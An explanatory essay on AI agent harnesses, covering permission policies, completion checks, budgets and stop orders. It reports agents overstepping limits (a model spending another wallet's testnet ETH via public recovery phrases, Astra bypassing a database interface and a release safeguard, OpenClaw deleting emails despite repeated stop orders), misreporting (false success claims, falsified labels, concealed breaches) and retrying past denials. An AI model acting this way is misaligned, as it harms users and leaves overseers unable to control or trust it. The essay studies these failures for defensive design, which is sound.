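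A developer can make this estimate unnecessary for some actions by listing those that always need approval, as OpenAI does in its confirmation policy. The policy helped the company's other GPT-5.6 models as well as Sol, cutting unauthorized transactions from 33.5% to 5.3% for Luna and from 24.6% to 4.6% for Terra. However, OpenAI counted unintended outcomes, not interruptions, so an agent that interrupted its user before every step could have scored just as well.

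Asking also achieves little if the agent doesn't wait for a real answer. For example, in AISI's tests, Astra correctly recognized that it needed permission, but then treated automated replies as permission and acted.

### What OpenAI's models did after a barrier

OpenAI built two tests that begin just after an agent is blocked in a simulated work environment. The percentages are for models at maximum reasoning effort.

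| Test | Source of the barrier | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | The environment, for example an access-denied error or a content restriction | Trying to get around the restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Denied actions | A second model that reviews commands | Retrying a similar command or bypassing the review | 5% | 0% |

Auto-review, the reviewer in the denied-actions test, is part of OpenAI's coding harness, Codex. It checks certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox. When it blocks one, it sends the agent the verdict and an instruction to avoid similar actions. The agent can then end the task or look for a safer alternative. In nearly all of its failures, Sol retried much the same command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer.

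One likely reason for the difference between 64% and 5% is that the agent can read what to avoid in the denial message but has to work it out from an access-denied error. Similarly, facts alone didn't stop Mythos 5's attack, but an explicit prohibition usually did. However, the two tests also have different standards. An agent passes the denied-command test if it finds a safer alternative, while in the warnings test an alternative fails if it violates the spirit of the restriction, which leaves more to the grader's judgment.

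Most situations in the warnings test had low stakes, and OpenAI ran both tests without the product's other safeguards, many of which would plausibly have stopped the workarounds. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the improvement didn't come from training on them. When OpenAI repeated the denied-actions test in a slightly updated form, Sol's rate was 7.3% and Astra's was still zero. That zero warrants the same caution as Astra's zero in the ExploitGym test.

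Astra got around barriers in OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks. In one case, a user asked it to add fake users to a staging workspace. The normal interface blocked access, so Astra used an administrator's connection to add them directly to the database. In another, a user asked for an emergency release from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main version, so Astra added an exception to the script and tried to release the code.

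In both cases, the user had asked for the result. The user with the emergency might have had the authority to waive the safeguard, but Astra had no evidence of that and should have asked. OpenAI's monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, though it flagged Astra less often overall.

Some of the same persistence makes agents useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that caused new kinds of failure during limited internal use, so the company paused access. A model that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something unwanted. If Sol had an independent 5% chance of defying each denial, a run with ten denials would have about a 40% chance of at least one violation.

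### The test-token case

On 26 June 2026, an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent testnet ETH from someone else's wallet to finish a coding task, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). OpenAI discovered this on 25 September and published its report in October.

The task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, part of the job was to replace placeholder addresses with working contracts on Sepolia. A contract here is a program that runs on a blockchain, and Sepolia is a network where developers test such programs before using the main Ethereum network. Developers pay a fee to put a contract on Sepolia, using test tokens that have no market value.

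Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that the model had permission to deploy contracts if it couldn't find existing ones. But OpenAI had given it no account with tokens and no permission to spend from an account it might find. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model first tried faucets, which give out test tokens, without success.

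The model then turned to recovery phrases, the lists of words that let software reconstruct the key to an account. Some phrases are public because developers commonly use them for testing. The model wrote a script that derived accounts from such phrases, checked the balances of 362 addresses and found one with enough tokens. In its reasoning, it considered whether using the tokens was ethical, and concluded that they were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia tokens were "valueless". It deployed the contracts and reported success without disclosing where the fee came from.

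The owner hadn't given the model permission to take the test tokens, and OpenAI couldn't have given it on the owner's behalf. This is true even though the model's view of the harm has some merit. Anyone who leaves test tokens in an account with a public key has to expect that somebody will take them, and a human developer might have done the same without much thought. The Block reports OpenAI's point that a model may put its own estimate of the harm in place of the owner's consent.

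This is the misuse of the asking formula described above. If the loss is zero, *pL* is also zero, and the agent never has to ask. The same reasoning could cause harm elsewhere. A backup agent might find that nobody has opened a held backup for 30 weeks and call it abandoned, though a legal hold is meant to preserve files that people may not need until the case comes to court.

Permission to deploy contracts arguably implied permission to pay the fee from an account supplied for that purpose. Since there was no such account, once the faucets failed the model could have returned the finished code with the placeholder addresses still in it and asked for test tokens. That would have left part of the task undone, but OpenAI could easily have completed it.

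### Duties after a breach

After spending the tokens, the model still should have disclosed where they came from and, if it had the authority, arranged to return the same amount. It had these duties only because it had already broken a limit. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty obligations, and Roderick Chisholm described a puzzle about them in 1963.

In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go and help his neighbors. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. All four statements can be true together, but a contradiction follows from them in standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation.

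The same thing happens with the backups. Here *b* means "the agent deletes a held backup", *r* means "the agent reports a breach", O(…) means "it ought to be that …", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then".

1. The agent ought not to delete a held backup: O(¬*b*).
2. It ought to be that if the agent deletes no held backup, it reports no breach: O(¬*b* → ¬*r*).
3. If the agent deletes a held backup, it ought to report a breach: *b* → O(*r*).
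4. The agent deletes a held backup: *b*.

Statements 1 and 2 together give O(¬*r*), so the agent ought not to report a breach. Statements 3 and 4 give O(*r*), so it ought to report one. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both.

One attempted repair puts the whole of statement 3 inside the obligation, as O(*b* → *r*). This removes the contradiction, but the statement no longer adds anything because it already follows from statement 1. If the agent deletes no held backup, any sentence that begins "if it deletes a held backup" is automatically true. Statement 1 therefore also implies "it ought to be that if the agent deletes a held backup, it hides the fact," so the logic gives no reason to prefer reporting to hiding.

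A plain list of prohibitions has much the same defect. It divides traces only into those with a violation and those without. Once an agent has deleted a held backup, its trace counts as a violation whatever the agent does next, even if it reports the deletion honestly. If a developer rewards the agent only when it appears to have broken no rules, the agent also has an incentive to hide the deletion.

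Many logicians deal with the paradox by ranking outcomes. In the best outcome, the agent deletes no held backup. In the next best, it deletes one but reports the deletion, and somebody reverses it. An outcome in which the agent conceals the deletion is worse. "If the agent deletes a held backup, it ought to report it" then means that, among the outcomes in which the agent deletes a held backup, it reports the deletion in the best ones. The original prohibition stays in force, but the outcomes that violate it are not all equally bad.

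Another solution is to assign the two duties to different times. Before the deletion, the agent must leave the backup alone, and afterwards it must report. This works here because the report follows the breach, but it doesn't fully solve Chisholm's example, in which the man would tell his neighbors before setting out.

An instruction can include what the agent should do if it breaks a rule: "If you delete a protected backup, stop deleting and tell me at once which one it was." This could go on a list of rules, but somebody has to think of it, because it doesn't follow from "delete nothing under legal hold". The report is urgent because the deleted data may stay on the disk only until something overwrites it, which the next weekly backup could do.

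The duty to restore is harder to turn into an instruction, because a repair can break another limit. The backup agent has no permission to write files to the server, so it would exceed its authority if it tried to recover the deleted backup itself. It could also overwrite data that a specialist might have recovered. It should disclose the deletion first and let someone with authority decide on the repair.

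Disclosure after a breach depends on the honesty of the agent that committed it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, includes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and took some step to deceive or conceal. The catalogue isn't a random sample, and it omits incidents that agents hid successfully.

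Asking the agent directly may not help. In a simulated research task run by the testing firm Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that when asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. For the backups, the harness's trace would be better evidence, since it would include the command that deleted a held file even if the agent's closing message left it out.

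## Deciding that a task is finished

An agent can wrongly report success in its closing message, as well as fail to mention a breach. Suppose the only limit on the backup clean-up is the age limit. The agent deletes all sixteen old backups, subtracts 320 GB from 800 GB and reports that the server is at 480 GB. But another program still has two of the deleted files open, so their space hasn't been freed and the server is still using 520 GB. The task isn't done, though the agent believes it is. The agent would have found the mistake if it had measured the disk usage.

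The actual state of a task can differ from what the agent believes, what it reports and what a check finds, and these three can also differ from each other. For example, an agent can reach its goal without noticing, or claim a success it has no reason to believe in, and a checker can reject finished work. Experiments usually compare the agent's report with the actual state of the system, because nobody can directly observe what the agent believes.

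### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

An agent stops too early if it ends the run before the goal condition holds. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a paper on finding faults in traces, calls this premature termination. It also defines a "termination miss", in which the agent gives its final answer but keeps reasoning or calling tools. That definition doesn't cover an agent that reaches its goal but keeps working without announcing it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a common failure in searches, where the agent keeps researching a topic after finding the key information.

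Carrying on usually wastes only time and money, but it is riskier for an agent that deletes things.

Both errors were common in earlier systems. MAST, a 2025 classification from UC Berkeley, sorts failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, based on 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses these types to attribute 12.4% of failures to agents that didn't recognize when a task was complete and 6.2% to agents that stopped too early. *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages differ between revisions of MAST, so they are only a rough historical guide.

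*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) measured both errors in simulated homes. It tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks, such as turning on a lamp. The agent saw only camera images and received no signal that an action had worked. It had to end each task with a report, which a program compared with the true state of the home. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But Doubao reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL reached the goal, it never reported anything and kept acting, mostly by moving around, until it ran out of steps.

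GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem and made a false report in 54.0% of episodes. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. The researchers then told the agents when something was out of reach or blocked their path. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its rate of correctly reported success rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it more often ran out of steps without reporting. Helping an agent act better therefore doesn't necessarily help it recognize when it has finished.

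Newer models have since replaced these. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newer ones on 25 simulated robot tasks, with three attempts at each. A hidden program judged the outcome and never told the agent its verdict.

| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
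| Failed attempts reported as failures | 14 of 20 | 14 of 38 | 12 of 41 |
| Failed attempts reported as successes | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |
| Failed attempts with no claim | 3 of 20 | 11 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Success claims that were true | 54 of 57 (95%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |

The last row is the one that matters to a user who has just read "done". It is calculated from the other rows and the published counts of correct success claims. Astra's figure is better partly because Astra failed less often and so had fewer failures to misreport. All the missing claims came from attempts that hit a limit on tool calls or time, so they are not errors of judgment. Astra has only 20 failures in the table, and judging whether a robot has stacked a block is harder in some ways than reading a disk gauge.

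*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. In 616 runs (6.2%), the agent falsely reported success, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. These false successes accounted for 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was fixed. This independent check may explain the difference, but Advani treats that as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks included it. In a second benchmark, the share was 75.8%, but that figure covers only failed runs with an explicit claim, and the agents ran on GPT-4o and models of its era.

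### When more evidence is worth gathering

Before it stops, an agent can usually check one more thing, which may make it surer of its answer but uses up time. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, write this choice as an objective for a model that gathers information in rounds and then answers:

maximize over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{aₜ = terminate} · *r*(*x*, *y*ₜ) ], with *t* running from 1 to *T*

- π is the policy, the rule by which the model chooses between continuing and terminating.
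- E is the average over problems, over what the model learns from its surroundings and over its own choices.
- *t* is the number of the round, and *T* is the most rounds allowed.
- aₜ is the choice in round *t*. The term 1{aₜ = terminate} equals 1 if the model terminates in that round and 0 otherwise, so only the round in which it stops counts.
- *x* is the problem, *y*ₜ is the answer at round *t*, and *r* is the score for that answer.
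- γ (gamma), which is above 0 and at most 1, reduces the score a little for every round used.

Suppose the backup agent has to work out which old backup is in use in production, and it reads one record per round. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

| Records read | Chance of being right | Expected score, γ = 0.9 | Expected score, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.495 |
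| 2 | 0.80 | **0.648** | 0.784 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.620 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.564 | **0.826** |

With γ = 0.9, the agent should stop after two records. Reading another is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of being right by more than 1/γ, or about 1.11, and going from 0.80 to 0.85 multiplies it by only about 1.06. With γ = 0.99, even the fourth record is worth reading.

Under these scores, a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, which makes sense for a quiz but not for a deletion. If a wrong answer scores −10, the expected score before discounting is 11*p* − 10, where *p* is the chance of being right. This is negative unless *p* is above about 0.91. None of the four chances is that high, so the agent's best choice is to never answer and leave the backups alone.

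A real agent has no table of its chances of success, so it must predict how much another round would help. CaRT trains a model to do this using pairs of nearly identical cases. For medical diagnosis, the researchers took simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient and had another model attempt a diagnosis 50 times after each question. They looked for a question whose answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labeled that point "terminate". Then they replaced that last question with one that left the success rate below 30%, and labeled the altered conversation "continue". GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers fine-tuned a small model on the conversations, explanations and labels.

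The pairs are meant to keep the model from learning a shortcut. A model fine-tuned on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. The model trained on pairs became more likely to stop when the patient gave the decisive answer.

CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than stopping after a fixed number of questions when the average length was the same, and it beat the original model and ordinary fine-tuning. It also did best on a mathematics competition, where the model had to decide whether to keep thinking. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not in its training data, but the original model and the ordinarily fine-tuned model did worse on these than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

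The evidence for the written explanations is weaker. On 102 conversations, half of which had enough information for a diagnosis, the original model made the right choice 56.7% of the time. Training on pairs without explanations raised this to 84.9%, but the full method reached only 66.3%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the version without explanations overfit, because a simple classifier built on the full model's internal representations did better on new cases. That test used only about 30 conversations.

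CaRT also needs many past cases with known answers, which a company may not have for its server clean-ups. Liu and Gottron, in *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, mention uses such as asking health officials about their priorities before allocating resources, where the agent can wait to act until it has asked enough questions. The backup agent could use the same skill to decide when it has checked a candidate thoroughly enough to delete it. But training only makes a good decision more likely, and the model still decides when to stop.

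### Evidence-carrying termination

In the preprint *When May an Agent Stop?*, Jason Liu (2026) has a program decide whether a task is finished. The agent can propose to finish, but the program accepts the proposal only if the trace contains evidence for every required answer.

1. Before the run, someone writes a contract that lists the required answers. For each one, it specifies which calculations the agent may use, which object and period the evidence must cover, how many pieces of evidence the answer needs, and how much rounding is acceptable. The agent can't change the contract during the run.
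2. As the agent works, software called an adapter turns each tool result into a receipt. The receipt identifies the call, the value returned, whether the call succeeded and what the value refers to. Together the receipts form a ledger.
3. When the agent thinks it has finished, it submits a certificate. For each answer, this states the value, the receipts behind it and the calculation that connects them. The certificate also includes digital fingerprints of the task and the ledger, so that the agent can't reuse it for a different run.
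4. A verifier compares the fingerprints and makes sure that no required answer is missing. It then looks up every receipt to confirm that the call succeeded and concerned the right object and dates. Finally, it repeats each calculation to see if it gets the same value.
5. If everything passes, the verifier returns "complete". Otherwise it returns "continue" and gives its reasons. It also returns "continue" if the verifier itself crashes.

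Sending the agent back to work avoids the early stops that stricter designs can cause. In a test reported in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the harness ended a run if the agent's report lacked a required marker. This rule cut short 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%.

Liu ran two studies on synthetic tasks in which an agent looks up, adds or compares records. The fixed study used 36 tasks, each in one sound version and eight faulty ones. A faulty version might lack an answer, cite evidence about the wrong object or show a success message despite a tool error. In all 288 faulty cases, the right decision was to continue. In the live study, agents could keep working after a refusal. The main analysis covered 22 tasks, with 66 runs that started with unfinished work and 66 that started with finished work.

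| Who or what decides | Fixed study: accepted without support | Fixed study: refused sound work | Live study: stopped too early | Live study: refused finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own word | 252 of 288 | 0 of 36 | – | – |
| An existing completion critic | 252 of 288 | 0 of 36 | 47 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| The critic inside its usual controller | – | – | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| A second model reading the whole trace | 56 of 288 | 18 of 36 | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 |
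| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 of 288 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

The main comparison in the fixed study, 0 against 252, makes the method look better than it is. The critic did no better than accepting the agent's own claim that it had finished, and Liu acknowledges that the faults match the defects the verifier looks for. In the live study, which is more informative, the method reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs, slightly more than the controller's 92, so it did not avoid premature stops simply by never accepting anything. Even zero errors in 66 runs is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

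The method averaged 0.9 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller, at an extra $0.0025. This overhead is negligible compared with losing a backup. The figures exclude the work of writing a contract and an adapter for each kind of task, which is a larger burden.

The studies used one combination of planner and model, and nobody has independently reproduced them. The method's guarantee assumes that the contract specifies the right requirements and that the adapter records results accurately. A certificate can be valid even when it relies on a false value returned by a tool.

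### What would prove "under 500 GB"

The tasks in these studies require answers, while the backup clean-up requires a change to a server. A certificate stating that 560 GB is in use could pass every check because good evidence supports it. The contract would therefore need an extra rule that the value must be below 500 GB, and Liu's list of calculations does not include such a rule.

The evidence should be a successful measurement of the disk that holds the backups on the staging server. The agent has to take this measurement at the end of the run, after the last deletion. The contract should also specify the unit, because some tools count in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger, so a reading of 480 would mean about 515 GB. Adding up the file sizes in a directory listing isn't enough, because the total would be 480 GB even if another program still had two deleted files open.

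A correct measurement still doesn't show which backups were deleted. There are about 63 billion ways to choose sixteen backups out of 40, and deleting any of these sets leaves the server at 480 GB. Only one set complies with the age limit, and none complies with all the limits. An agent whose sixteen deletions included the three backups under legal hold and the one production is using would still get its certificate.

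Other evidence suggests this gap is common. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that 27–78% of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. Those runs ended in the correct state, so checking only the final state would miss the breaches.

A better contract would also require a list of the deleted backups, with receipts for the age, hold status and production use of each. The verifier could then refuse the certificate if the agent had deleted the wrong sixteen backups. But this check would happen after the deletions, so the harness still needs a separate check before each one. And if the person who writes the contract doesn't know about legal holds, the contract will omit them and the verifier won't catch the deletion of a backup under hold.

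### Using a second model as the judge

Having another model decide whether the agent is finished is much easier than writing a contract. Claude Code's /goal command does this by letting the user set a completion condition. After each turn, a small, fast model checks whether the condition holds, and if not, Claude starts another turn, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. The goal clears when the condition is met or when the model judges it impossible.

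The checking model hasn't done the work, which may make it less likely to excuse shortcomings. However, Daily Dose of Data Science's *Claude Code's /goal Command* explains that it decides by reading the conversation, and daily.dev points out that it can judge only what the agent has put there. If the agent writes that the server is at 480 GB without measuring the disk, the checking model has little evidence beyond that claim. Auto mode's classifier avoids this kind of influence by not reading the agent's prose.

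Advani had five models judge customer-service runs for false success under various instructions. The score was the probability that a judge would rate a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of completion. A simple program trained on the words in each run scored about 0.83. If people could review only a tenth of the runs, they would find 72% of the false successes by using the program to choose which runs to review, and 13% by using the best judge. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The program isn't reliable enough to work alone either, since half the runs it flagged for that review were real successes.

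Model judges also reject good work. The second model in Jason Liu's live study refused to accept finished work in 21 of 66 runs. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes a verifier that kept rejecting adequate answers until the repeated revisions turned a success into a failure. For the backup agent, a wrong refusal at 480 GB could lead it to delete a seventeenth backup.

A program is better than a model at checking anything it can measure. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani passes on the advice to give /goal deterministic criteria. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can also run a script whenever the agent tries to stop. A script that measures disk space uses almost no compute, and a confident message from the agent can't change its result. A model is more useful for conditions that are hard to write as a script, such as "the report explains why each protected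 backup is still there".

Neither kind of judge should use "under 500 GB" as its only condition. With all the limits in force, the agent correctly stops at 560 GB, and a judge that sends it back to work pushes it to delete a protected backup. *openJiuwen* (2026), which describes a harness for coding agents, lets the evaluator return "blocked" as well as "continue" and "complete", and keeps these verdicts separate from limits on time and attempts. The verdict can come from the agent, a separate evaluator or both. For the backups, the condition could be "less than 500 GB is in use, or no remaining backup meets the rules for deletion". A script could check both parts if it had the list of legal holds and the record of what production is using.

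## Budgets, deadlines and orders to stop

The backup agent can't reach its goal, so something other than success has to end the run. A developer can set limits in advance, and a person can order the agent to stop while it is running.

### What each limit catches and misses

| Limit on | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turns or tool calls | An agent that goes round in circles | A single call with a large effect |
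| Time | A call that hangs and so never uses up the next one | Damage done quickly |
| Money or tokens | Long conversations, which make every turn more expensive | Harmful actions that cost nothing, such as deletions |
| Repeated failures | An agent that keeps retrying something broken | Loops in which every call succeeds |
| Irreversible actions | Damage that mounts up | Wasted effort, and any harmful action within the cap |

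A turn is one model reply plus the tool calls it requests, so a cap on turns may allow more calls than turns. The harness can apply the first three limits without understanding the task, since it counts the calls and has its own clock. Reaching a limit doesn't have to end the run permanently. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, goes back to asking the user after its classifier repeatedly blocks the agent.

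Irreversible actions are harder to count because someone first has to decide which actions are irreversible. *Predictable task execution*, a guidance document from Amazon Web Services, recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk and reversibility. Following this, a developer could let the backup agent list files freely but cap its deletions.

The cap of 60 tool calls does almost nothing to limit damage in the backup clean-up. One shell command can delete all 40 backups, and even listing them and deleting them one at a time takes only 41 calls. Lowering the cap doesn't solve this, because the careful run takes 46 calls, mostly for checks, and any cap that allows 46 calls also allows an agent to delete every backup. A cap of 17 calls would allow one call to list the backups and at most 16 single deletions, but an agent could make that many only by skipping the checks.

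A cap of 16 deletions limits the loss to 320 GB and leaves at least 24 backups. Those 16 could still include all four protected backups, so the agent also needs the rules about legal holds and production. The harness has to count backups rather than commands, because one command can delete many files. The simplest way to do this is to replace the general shell with a delete tool that accepts one backup at a time.

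A cap can also stop a run that is going well. Suppose the agent lists and checks the backups in 33 calls, loses 19 to a faulty connection and then deletes eight backups, which uses up its 60 calls. The server is at 640 GB, four eligible backups remain, and the agent can no longer measure the disk. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a run that reaches the cap on turns ends with an error and no closing message, so the user would have to learn about the eight deletions from the trace. A harness can avoid this by reserving a few calls for a final measurement and report.

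### Infinite loops in published projects

Hou and colleagues searched published code for infinite agentic loops, which they define as failures in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. A feedback path is a route by which the result of one step leads back to an earlier one. Every agent has such paths, and most are harmless, but a path becomes a problem when the only way out depends on something uncertain, such as the model's next reply.

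In an NVIDIA project for building virtual assistants, if the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. The code doesn't count the attempts, so if the model kept returning nothing, it could keep calling the model with a longer conversation each time.

The researchers' detector, IAL-SCAN, reads a project's code without running it.

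1. It translates the code into a common description of loops, model calls, tool calls, stored state, limits and exits. This works for projects built on any of eight agent frameworks.
2. It connects these elements in a graph. Some connections don't appear as loops in the project's own code, because the framework passes a tool's result back to the model or hands work from one agent to another. The detector therefore includes a model of how each framework behaves.
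3. It looks for cycles in the graph that the program can reach and that contain a costly step or one that makes the stored state grow.
4. For each cycle, it works out what determines whether the program goes round again, and whether any limit covers the whole cycle.
5. A language model filters out doubtful candidates, and people review the rest.

The researchers ran it on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. The first four steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74. The reviewers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the projects tested.

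That percentage is probably too low. The researchers found seven more failures by checking alerts from two other methods, and the detector can't find agents that get stuck for reasons that don't appear in the code. The filter's results also vary between runs, and two repeats kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. The reviewers confirmed failures by reading the code, so the figure doesn't show how often these loops fail to stop in practice.

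The most common faults were missing limits on retries (17 cases), rounds of tool calls (16) and turns in conversations between agents (14). In 65 of the 68 cases, the loop could run up a large bill and tie up the model service. In 19, it could also fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in.

The software these projects used offered limits. LangChain and CrewAI can cap iterations, LangGraph can limit recursion, the OpenAI Agents SDK can cap turns, and AutoGen lets developers set termination conditions. Hou and colleagues explain that developers may omit these limits, set them to ineffective values or put them outside the path that repeats. In the bisheng project, the loop is inside the code that calls the model, so a framework that counted the agent's turns would probably count the whole loop as one call.

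The backup clean-up could have a similar fault. Suppose a script starts the agent with its cap of 60 calls, checks disk use afterwards, and restarts the agent if the server isn't below 500 GB. The four protected backups keep the server at 560 GB, so the script never stops, and each new run gets another 60 calls. A cap on deletions would also reset with each run unless the script kept a running total.

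### Setting a budget

Anthropic's toolkit lets developers cap an agent's turns and its spending in dollars. Without these limits, the agent's loop runs until Claude finishes on its own, which Anthropic considers fine for well-defined tasks but risky for open-ended ones such as "improve this codebase". Anthropic recommends a budget as a good default for agents in production. The toolkit also returns separate errors for running out of turns, money or attempts to produce output in a required format. This is useful because an agent that ran out of money may only need a larger budget, while one that used up its formatting attempts probably has a fault that a larger budget won't fix.

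AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* recommends writing down, before deployment, what counts as success, the maximum duration, the token budget, the memory allocation and the conditions for ending a run early. Long runs should also pause at set points for a decision on whether to continue, change course or stop. For the backup agent, the best point is after the checks and before the first deletion, when the user can still keep all 40 backups.

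According to AWS, an agent that delegates work should pass on its remaining time and budget, because otherwise the limit on the first agent means little. AWS leaves this to the workflow's designer and suggests that some systems can put the remaining budget in the second agent's system prompt. The harness still has to enforce that budget. If an agent with 40 calls left starts three others and gives each of them 40, they can make 120 calls between them, so the harness should divide the remainder or keep one shared count.

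AWS also suggests loosening specifications whose limits are never reached. That makes sense for computing time, which the advice is mainly about, but an unreached cap on deletions is not a good reason to raise it. A cap of sixteen deletions that no run has reached hasn't interfered with any work, and it still protects against a later run that would otherwise make forty.

### The OpenClaw email case

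In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, describes Yue's screenshots of what followed. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. The agent replied that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

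The public evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. She believes the size of her inbox triggered compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent later said it remembered the instruction, but Yue had just repeated it in her question, so the agent's answer isn't evidence that it still had the instruction when it began deleting. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent then saved the rule in a memory file that survives compaction. This should keep the rule available to the model, but it doesn't ensure that the model follows the rule.

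Compaction could explain why the deletions started, but it explains less well why they continued, since Yue had only just sent her orders to stop. OpenClaw already had a command that would probably have worked. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* cites a reply on X pointing out that the single word "stop" aborts a run. Yue never sent that word by itself, and the harness recognized only certain complete messages as orders to stop, so it apparently passed hers to the model as ordinary conversation.

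Shortly afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) added more phrases to the list, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and began accepting punctuation after them. All three of Yue's messages are now on the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. The harness still requires the phrase to be the whole message, so "Stop, you're deleting my emails!" would presumably fail. A rule that matched "stop" anywhere in a message would also halt the agent on "don't stop until you've checked every folder". A stop button would avoid the need to interpret language.

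### Why a message is weaker than a halt

By default, OpenClaw delivers an ordinary message to the agent at the next "model boundary", when the harness next calls the model. A command already running continues until then. One of the commands in Yue's screenshots included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a command that loops through a mailbox could delete many emails before the model received the message.

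After a stop message arrives, the model still has to interpret it correctly and put it ahead of the task. Researchers have found that some models, in some tests, interfere with their own shutdown to finish a task. A halt in the harness doesn't depend on the model complying, because the harness stops calling the model and runs no more of its tool calls.

### What a stop has to reach

Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started. A shell command may still be running, and other calls may be waiting in a queue. The agent may have set up a job to run overnight, or started sub-agents, which may have started more. It may also have credentials that will work until next week.

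OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes how this agent harness handles an order to stop. If the user types "/stop" in the chat, OpenClaw ends the current work, clears the queue and cancels the active sub-agents and their descendants. Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background keep running. According to OpenClaw's help page, the user can end one of these by asking the agent to kill it, but that is little help if the agent itself is misbehaving.

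A deadline can end less of a job than an order to stop. In OpenClaw, sub-agents keep running after the agent that started them finishes or times out, so a time limit on the first agent doesn't limit the whole job.

Restarting the computer or closing the application may not stop an agent permanently. OpenClaw can resume interrupted sub-agents after a restart, but it treats an explicit stop as final. A function in Cloudflare's agent software stops a sub-agent immediately, but the sub-agent starts again the next time something calls it. If Anthropic's general-purpose agent Cowork is closed when a scheduled task is due, it runs the task when the user reopens the application, according to a notice quoted in Willison (2026).

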